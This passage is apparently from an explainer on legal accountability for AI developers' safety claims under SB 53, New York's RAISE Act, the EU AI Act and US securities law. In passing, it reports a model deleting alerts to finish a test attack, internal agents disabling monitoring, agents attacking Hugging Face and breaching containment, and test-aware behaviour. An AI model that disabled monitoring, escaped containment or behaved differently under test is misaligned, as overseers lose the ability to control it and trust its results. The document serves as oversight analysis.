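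But the text fits the Midas Project's reading better. The safeguards column contains conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy. An appendix on misalignment safeguards also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of five claims that can show a model is safe enough. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could almost never use that claim. The more natural reading is that OpenAI must address misalignment for every High cybersecurity model it uses widely inside the company, and can do so by showing that the model lacks autonomy.

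Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All three are critics of OpenAI or work on AI safety advocacy, and no court or regulator has published a view.

### How much autonomy did the model have?

The two readings differ mainly in what OpenAI had to prove. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI needed evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while OpenAI argues that the safeguards were unnecessary unless the model had it. The framework's appendix suggests autonomy tests for providing the evidence the Midas Project describes.

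OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well models complete command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that these tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had shown no such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

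Some evidence in the card points toward autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in emulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one scenario, the model set off too many alarms to finish its attack, so it found a key in a log, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar methods without success. This shows some skill at disabling monitoring, but it does not show that the model was misaligned, because the scenario called for an attack.

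Other evidence supports OpenAI. The model solved none of the multi-stage challenges Irregular gave it and failed the hardest scenarios that tested whether it could evade defenses. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it can include deceiving people when an attack requires it. A model can work for tens of hours without being able to complete a serious attack alone.

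OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It added safeguards because it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but it treated weak evidence on autonomy as a reason not to add them. If it had handled autonomy the way it handled hacking, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading, unless its substitute tests were good enough to rule autonomy out.

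OpenAI did monitor its internal use of the model and said the results suggested a low tendency toward misalignment, but it reviewed this activity only afterward. It wrote that such monitoring "does not protect against harm" in the way that an adequate safeguards report for internal use would require. If the framework required that report, the monitoring alone would not have been enough.

A court might still not find a breach. OpenAI could argue that it treated the model as High only as a precaution and never found that the model had reached that level. The framework also lets the company's leadership accept remaining risks. But it says that systems reaching High "must have safeguards" that sufficiently reduce the risk, and OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with High capability, so a reader who saw only the introduction would have expected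 all of those safeguards.

### Can a later document narrow an earlier promise?

SB 53 lets large developers weaken their frameworks without anyone's permission. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that complying takes little more than choosing a voluntary plan, being honest about it and "changing it as needed".

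OpenAI wrote that it would make its intended meaning "more explicit" in future versions of the framework, and did not present its note as a change. If the framework did not already have that meaning, a paragraph in a system card was a poor way to change it, because SB 53 requires the developer to publish the modified framework itself. OpenAI would then have had until March 7, 2026 to do so, counting from the card's release.

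Even a properly published change should not excuse an earlier violation, because the Act penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and does not make later versions retroactive. The Act does leave a gap, because a developer has 30 days to publish a change. The developer could argue that it had already adopted a weaker rule internally when it released a model, even though the public could still see only the stricter one. The Attorney General could reply that the Act is meant to let the public know which rules apply, and that a secret change defeats that purpose.

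The good-faith exception would not settle the matter either, because it protects statements, and the duty to comply with a framework is separate. If OpenAI honestly misread its own rule, the exception might protect its statements about compliance but not its failure to have the safeguards in place. A judge could still consider an honest mistake when deciding how severe the violation was.

OpenAI would have less freedom to interpret its own wording in a contract, because courts can read ambiguous terms against the party that wrote them. In California, section 1654 of the Civil Code allows this as a last resort. A party also usually cannot change a contract by announcing later what it meant. If a customer's contract had included the framework, calling its wording ambiguous would have helped the customer.

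SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A court could borrow the idea, because the developer alone chooses the words and the Act directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. OpenAI would answer that a framework is not a contract and that a company should have clear warning before the state penalizes it. That answer is weaker than usual here, because OpenAI wrote the rule it would be calling unclear.

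The argument also assumes that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally required framework in February. In Nolan's report, OpenAI disputes what the framework means but not its legal status. If the required framework was a different document, the state would have had to rely on the ban on misleading statements, where the good-faith exception does apply. OpenAI disclosed both its interpretation and its lack of good autonomy tests, which would help it show good faith.

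### Two sets of promises

The legal status of the Preparedness Framework became clearer on May 28, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance. It states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law. It still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach and says that the two documents together describe the company's practices. But the new document is the one California can enforce directly, and its promises are much looser.

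| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | High: requires listed safeguards, including against misalignment in large-scale internal use | Tier 2: lists no safeguards for this tier, promises "appropriate" ones |
| Model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Critical: halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no express halt to development |
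| Release while risks remain too high | Prohibited for High and Critical models | Prohibited if risks exceed "acceptable" levels |

If OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex under the newer document, the Midas Project would have no specific misalignment requirement to cite. It would have to argue that the safeguards were not "appropriate" or that the remaining risk was not "acceptable", and OpenAI makes both judgments. The Preparedness Framework would still have some legal effect, because if OpenAI falsely told the public that it was following that framework, the statement could be misleading about how it manages catastrophic risk.

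Anthropic made a similar split before SB 53 took effect. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

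Keeping a voluntary policy separate lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. A law that punished every failure would encourage developers to promise less. Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's flexibility arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good technical standards. But California can't enforce many of the most specific promises in a company's safety policies.

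### Criticism after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's February argument depended on the model's lack of long-range autonomy. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as reported by Xinhua. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model.

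Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were this time, since the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy. The attack shows that the danger OpenAI's framework described in 2025, a model bypassing sandboxes and monitoring, was realistic. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, because the models were different.

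Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also questioned whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development. Johnston thought a plain reading suggested they had, but he acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. One of the framework's two tests requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

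In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. The framework therefore seems to have influenced OpenAI's decisions even without a court order, but the company itself decided when its models had reached the threshold and how much work to pause.

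Monitoring remained weak. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disputed safeguards were meant to address a similar risk.

California has not publicly enforced SB 53 over any of these events. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building a program to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). When he sued OpenAI in November, news reports named the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as the grounds, not SB 53.

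The choice makes sense because Bonta can use the older laws to challenge misleading statements about any safety practice, without proving a catastrophic risk or a breach of a framework. SB 53 allows a far larger penalty per violation, but the $2,500 penalties under the older laws could add up to more if a misleading statement reached many people.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The version the legislature passed that June would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead relies on published frameworks, incident reports and penalties for false statements.

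| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main target | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for penalties | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |

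New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. Its staff could notice a change in a framework sooner than a prosecutor who waits for complaints. But the law leaves developers to write most of their own commitments, so it would not have settled whether OpenAI's safeguards depended on long-range autonomy.

### Has federal law replaced these statutes?

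No federal law appears to have displaced either statute by early December 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. None of these clauses lets the White House cancel SB 53.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. President Trump has also issued executive orders on AI, but an order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Congress would have to pass a law, or a court would have to find that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides the state law. The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy is mainly about models' answers, so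 it seems unlikely to override a duty to publish a safety framework.

A federal law could also preserve much of what the states have done. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on the states' frontier safety laws. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the plan "reverse federalism" because it would turn rules from California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. The institute also mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released at about the same time. If Congress copied SB 53's approach, developers would have one set of rules, but they would probably still write most of their own promises.

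### The example claim under SB 53

Suppose the school's chatbot runs on a frontier model from a large developer, and the example claim appears in the system card that the developer uses as its transparency report. SB 53 still does not cover the claim, because giving self-harm instructions to a pupil is not a catastrophic risk. The developer could have invented all 1,000 tests without breaking the Act's ban on misleading statements. California would have to use its general consumer protection laws to act against the developer.

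The Act would apply if the claim were about weapons, for example: "In 1,000 single-message tests before release, the model gave no instructions for making a biological weapon. Longer conversations were not tested." The first sentence of the claim would have to be accurate, and the developer could not mislead readers by hiding a failed set of tests. If an honest grading mistake made that sentence false, the good-faith exception could protect the developer, provided its grading methods were reasonable.

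The second sentence could cause the developer more trouble. If the developer promised in its framework to test long conversations for help with biological weapons, the sentence would be a public admission that it broke that promise. The good-faith exception would not apply, because the violation would be the failure to test, not the statement about it. If the developer promised only "appropriate evaluations", the sentence would probably not show a violation.

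The broad claim "Our models are rigorously tested for safety" could also fall under SB 53, even if it appears on a trust center. The state would have to show that readers would take "safety" to include catastrophic risks, which would be easier on a page about biological weapons than on one about homework. The developer could then defend the claim as an honest and reasonable description of its testing, and the Attorney General could ask for the test records to check that defense.

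## What does EU law require safety documentation to say?

EU law requires developers to tell regulators far more than the example claim contains, but it lets them keep most of it from the public. The AI Act sets out what a developer must document and who may see it. Companies that sign a code of practice send the European Commission a detailed report on each of their most advanced models, but a school or a parent may see only a summary. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive separately prohibits companies from misleading consumers, even with true statements.

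### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025. *Article 53*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a developer to keep technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The developer must provide it on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

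The developer must also give companies that plan to build the model into their own products enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as permitted uses, the license and the maximum input length, but it doesn't include safety test results. A company building a homework assistant could still argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without knowing that safeguards weaken in long conversations.

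The only document Article 53 requires developers to publish is a summary of the training content. The article does not require a public system card.

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, these developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

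### Instructions for high-risk systems

Customers are entitled to more information when they buy a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and clear. The instructions must state the accuracy the customer can expect and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

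The example claim would fall short of this standard because it gives a past result but not what the customer should expect. The provider acknowledges a gap in its testing in the second sentence, but it has to describe foreseeable dangers whether or not it has tested for them. The danger in this case was easy to foresee after OpenAI warned about long conversations in August 2025.

The school probably could not use Article 13, though. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate what pupils have learned, but not a chatbot that only helps with homework. The rules are also not yet in force. The digital omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). It did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models.

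### What a Model Report contains

The Act does not specify how to assess systemic risk. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do it. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the chapter, and they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework. For most systemic risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and outline the safeguards for each tier. It must also explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it decides that the risk is acceptable. The company chooses its own tiers, but if it followed the Code properly, the AI Office should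 be able to tell what result would cross the next one. Mowshowitz complained that outsiders could not tell this for Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold.

The company then writes a Model Report before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to explain in detail why it judges the risks acceptable. The explanation must include a safety margin that accounts for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people bypass. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In a system card, a developer can write "we found no evidence" without explaining further, but in a Model Report it must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable despite the limits of its search.

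The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored each test and tried to draw out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples are too few to expose most grading problems. If the grader got 1% of answers wrong, five random samples would contain no mistake about 95% of the time (0.99^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for a claim based on 1,000 tests.

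Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the changed version. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets "summarised versions" of the framework and the report only "as necessary", and companies can leave out details to protect their safeguards or commercial secrets.

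| Document | Who receives it | Safety test results |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Required |
| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Not on the minimum list |
| Training content summary | Everyone | None |
| Model Report | AI Office | All results relevant to systemic risks |
| Summary of the Model Report | The public, where necessary | High-level description |
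| Instructions for a high-risk system, from December 2027 | Organizations that use the system | Expected accuracy and foreseeable risks |

The Code's incident rules cover harm to a single person, unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk. A signatory must report to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model directly or indirectly led to a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. This duty applies even if the causal link is only reasonably likely. If the pupil in the example were seriously injured, the developer would probably have to file a report, but the Code would give the pupil's parents no right to read it.

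### What signing changes

The Commission lists 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act.

Companies that do not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it must take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so it is not a complete defense.

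A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law, since it could try to show that it met the Act's requirements in another way. SB 53 is stricter on this point, but it holds a developer only to the framework the developer wrote, whereas the Commission can also object that the framework is inadequate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The rules become enforceable only in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI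 Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for failing to carry out the Act's duties and for giving the Commission "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or through negligence. The word "incomplete" matters most for scoped claims. A developer could be fined for a true statement if, for example, it answered a formal request about self-harm testing with the first sentence of the example claim and left out a failed set of longer tests.

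According to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was time for AI companies "to get their house in order". Regnier also mentioned recalling models in extreme cases, and *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

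The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews). This is the clearest sign so far that the regulator will not simply accept whatever a developer chooses to document.

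In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* described further questions. The Commission asked about every instance in which the companies' models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. An answer that left out incidents, as California alleges OpenAI's public disclosures did, could lead to a fine.

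The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say this exemption covers incidents during testing. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which would make little sense if the exemption covered everything before release. The exemption would be even harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, if it was already on sale in the EU at the time.

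The AI Office also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the experts who wrote the safety chapter had called for 100 in the office's safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules.

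### True statements that mislead consumers

The AI Act has few rules on how developers advertise their safety tests to consumers, but the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers such advertising. Under Article 6, a statement can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct" when its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a decision such as whether to buy. The subjects the article covers include the "results and material features of tests" on a product, which could describe most of a system card.

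A company breaches Article 7 if it leaves out information that consumers need for their decision, or hides it or provides it unclearly or too late, and this is likely to affect what they decide. Courts consider how much space the company had and whether it provided the information elsewhere. A developer could reasonably use a link in a ten-second video, but omitting "Longer conversations were not tested" from a web page would be hard to justify by lack of space.

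The average consumer in EU law is reasonably well informed and observant, but in *Compass Banca* (2024) the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. If a company can foresee that a practice will mainly affect a group that is vulnerable because of its age, courts assess the practice from the perspective of an average member of that group. An advertisement aimed at teenagers therefore has to be clear to an average teenager.

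Taking care to be accurate does not excuse a false claim. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that certain hotels were available only through it. Its contracts guaranteed this, but the hotels broke them. The Court of Justice held that the claim could be misleading however careful the agency had been. A developer whose grader missed some bad answers would be in a similar position, and would not have the good-faith exception that SB 53 provides.

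Italy's competition authority applied these rules in 2016, when it fined Volkswagen €5 million over diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and over advertising that presented the cars as environmentally friendly. Volkswagen later challenged the fine because Germany had punished it for the same conduct. A chatbot that behaves better when it recognizes a test could produce a similar gap between test results and ordinary use, although Volkswagen installed its software deliberately.

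The Directive could also let consumers benefit from the Code of Practice. If a company advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, the advertisement can be misleading. A developer that advertised on its trust center that it had signed the Code might therefore face enforcement by a consumer authority as well as the AI Office. Consumers can also seek compensation or end their contracts, but a school cannot use the Directive because it is not a consumer.

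### The example claim in the EU

The AI Office would not accept the example claim as sufficient evidence that a systemic risk was acceptable. It would first have to decide whether self-harm instructions pose such a risk. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for others, and an appendix gives public mental health as an example. Because so many people use chatbots, the AI Office could reasonably include self-harm, but a developer could argue that the risk does not come from the advanced capabilities the Act is concerned with.

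If self-harm counted, the developer would have to explain how it chose and graded the 1,000 messages, provide samples and justify its safety margin. The margin would have to allow for a failure rate of up to 0.3% on single messages and an unknown rate in long conversations. State-of-the-art testing would probably also include long conversations, since OpenAI already simulates them. If self-harm did not count, the developer could include the example claim in its ordinary technical documentation, and the AI Office would have much less reason to question it.

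Either way, the pupil's parents would probably never see the fuller version, because the Act's confidentiality rules protect what developers submit. They might get some of it through a court order in an injury case. They may eventually learn more about ChatGPT through the Digital Services Act. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026 (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). Services in that category must assess risks to minors and to mental well-being and later publish a report, with confidential parts removed.

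Under the consumer rules, a parent in Berlin who saw both sentences of the example claim would have little basis for a complaint, provided the sentences were true and the developer had not hidden worse results. An advertisement with only the first sentence would probably mislead by omission. It is less certain that the broad claim would mislead, because the Directive tolerates exaggeration that nobody takes literally. But a court can require the developer to prove the factual part of that claim, which is that it tested its models.

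The developer's Model Report might supply that proof, or show how little the tests covered. However, a consumer authority might not be able to get the report from the AI Office, and might have to demand the test records from the developer. Conversely, GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests that regulators use a company's public advertisements to find intended behaviors that it left out of the model specification it gives the AI Office.

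## What can investors hold a developer to?

An investor who loses money on an AI developer's shares can sue over a misleading safety claim, even one the developer wrote for customers. US securities law is strictest about the documents a company uses to first sell shares to the public, in which even an innocent mistake can make the company liable. For claims made elsewhere, the investor usually has to prove that the company knew the claim was misleading or recklessly ignored the truth. These rules became more important in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June and Anthropic followed in November.

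### Rule 10b-5

The main antifraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted in 1942. An investor who sues under it over a company's statement has to prove six things:

- a false or misleading statement of material fact
- scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness
- a connection with the purchase or sale of securities
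- reliance on the statement
- a financial loss
- that the deception caused the loss

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. Investors can prove reliance more easily than plaintiffs in a contract case can. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts may presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly. A shareholder could therefore sue over a system card without having read it.

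Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share because a false test result has inflated the price. When the truth comes out, the price falls to $80. If $5 of that drop comes from a fall in the whole market, the investor can claim about $15.

Many investor suits fail for lack of scienter, the intent to deceive. The complaint must include facts that make that intent at least as likely as any innocent explanation. A developer that didn't know its grading software had missed some bad answers would probably win. The SEC has an easier task because it does not have to prove reliance or loss. When a company is offering or selling securities, the SEC can also use a separate provision that requires only negligence.

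Documents written for customers can meet the third requirement. *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998) concerned medical journal advertisements for Felbatol, an epilepsy drug that turned out to cause a fatal blood disorder in some patients. A federal appeals court held that detailed technical advertisements could support a securities claim, because analysts might use them to value the company. The investors later lost because they failed to show scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness). A system card is at least as technical, and it describes a product the developer's revenue may depend on.

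### How courts treat hedged statements

Courts expect investors to discount a company's self-praise. In 2009, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by shareholders of JPMorgan Chase, which had called its risk management "highly disciplined". The court found this too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. Admitting uncertainty can also help a company. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the same court rejected claims over a health insurer's statements about following regulations, partly because Cigna had called the regulations complicated and changing, which suggested caution.

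Under Rule 10b-5, a company can be liable to investors for a half-truth but usually not for silence. The Supreme Court unanimously drew this distinction in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage tanks for a high-sulfur fuel oil but had not discussed an international rule that would sharply reduce demand for the fuel. Its share price fell by about 41% after it announced a drop in storage business. The Court held that investors could not sue over a "pure omission" under the rule's ban on misleading statements. They had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared this to the difference between a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake and one who admits only to having had dessert.

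A developer that publishes nothing about self-harm tests therefore faces little risk of liability under Rule 10b-5. But if it publishes a clean result for single messages while hiding bad results for long conversations, it has told investors a half-truth, which can violate the rule.

A company cannot avoid liability just by adding "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court explained that such an opinion can mislead if the company does not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the company leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" would assume that the company had asked a lawyer. "We believe this model poses low risk" similarly implies that somebody did a serious assessment. But a company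 does not have to mention every fact against its opinion, since investors know that opinions often rest on mixed evidence.

A company can mislead investors in its risk factors, the section of a filing that lists what could go wrong, by describing a past event as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica had already done so and Facebook allegedly knew it. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue.

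### Forecasts and first share sales

A 1995 law gives companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. Private investors cannot win a lawsuit over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if they fail to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. With suitable warnings, the safe harbor would cover "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models," but it would not cover "Our safeguards blocked 99% of attacks," because that describes the past.

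The safe harbor does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company therefore lacks this extra protection when investors know least about it, though it can still argue that its warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone.

IPO documents also fall under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement a company files with the SEC.

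| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Statements connected with trading in securities | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
| Company's state of mind | Intent or recklessness | Irrelevant |
| Reliance | Required, but often presumed | Usually not required |
| Silence about a material fact | Not enough by itself | Enough if the rules required disclosure |
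| Who can sue | Buyers and sellers | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement |

The Supreme Court has called the company's liability under section 11 "virtually absolute". Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot, though it can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the price to fall.

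### SolarWinds and its Security Statement

The closest precedent for a trust center is *SEC v. SolarWinds*. SolarWinds sells Orion, software for monitoring computer networks. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in Orion updates that went to about 18,000 customers. The company's share price fell by about a quarter in the two days after it disclosed the attack.

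Before the attack, SolarWinds had posted a Security Statement on its website for customers who asked about its practices. In it, the company said it followed a government security framework, developed software securely, monitored its network, required complex passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, who led its security work. The SEC quoted an internal presentation in which Brown called access to critical systems "inappropriate". It also alleged that the password for one company server was "solarwinds123".

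SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, not investors. In a July 2024 ruling, Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, rejected that argument because investors could read the website too. He found that security was plainly material for a company whose customers cared so much about it. He let the SEC pursue fraud claims over the passages on access controls and passwords, which were specific enough to compare with the company's practices. He did not need to decide whether the statement's other three subjects could support a claim by themselves.

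Engelmayer dismissed most of the rest of the case. SolarWinds had said in press releases, blog posts and podcasts that it valued security highly, and he treated this as puffery. He rejected the SEC's claim about risk factors because the company had warned in stark terms that hackers might get in. He also found that the SEC's criticism of the company's first announcement of the attack relied too much on hindsight.

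After both sides had gathered evidence, SolarWinds asked in April 2025 for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. It argued that the evidence showed it had required approval for employees' access, reviewed their permissions and enforced password rules, as it had said it did. The SEC had found some lapses, SolarWinds said, but no reasonable reader would take a description of security practices as a promise of perfection. The SEC replied that the failures were widespread and lasted for years, and that Brown knew about them.

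AI developers could have the same argument about their safeguards. For instance, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats for most of a year. If a developer claimed that such classifiers covered all its traffic, it would have trouble calling a gap of that size an isolated lapse.

Engelmayer never ruled on the motion. The parties told him in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle, and on November 20 the SEC dropped the case permanently. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing. The SEC said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position in any other case.

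The July 2024 ruling still stands. It does not bind other judges, and Engelmayer had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. But lawyers can cite it to argue that a security page written for customers may support a securities fraud claim if the page describes specific practices. A Texas judge had earlier let SolarWinds' shareholders proceed with a lawsuit over the Security Statement and other claims, and the company settled for $26 million. Shareholders can bring such cases even when the SEC does not pursue its own.

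### Safety claims in other industries

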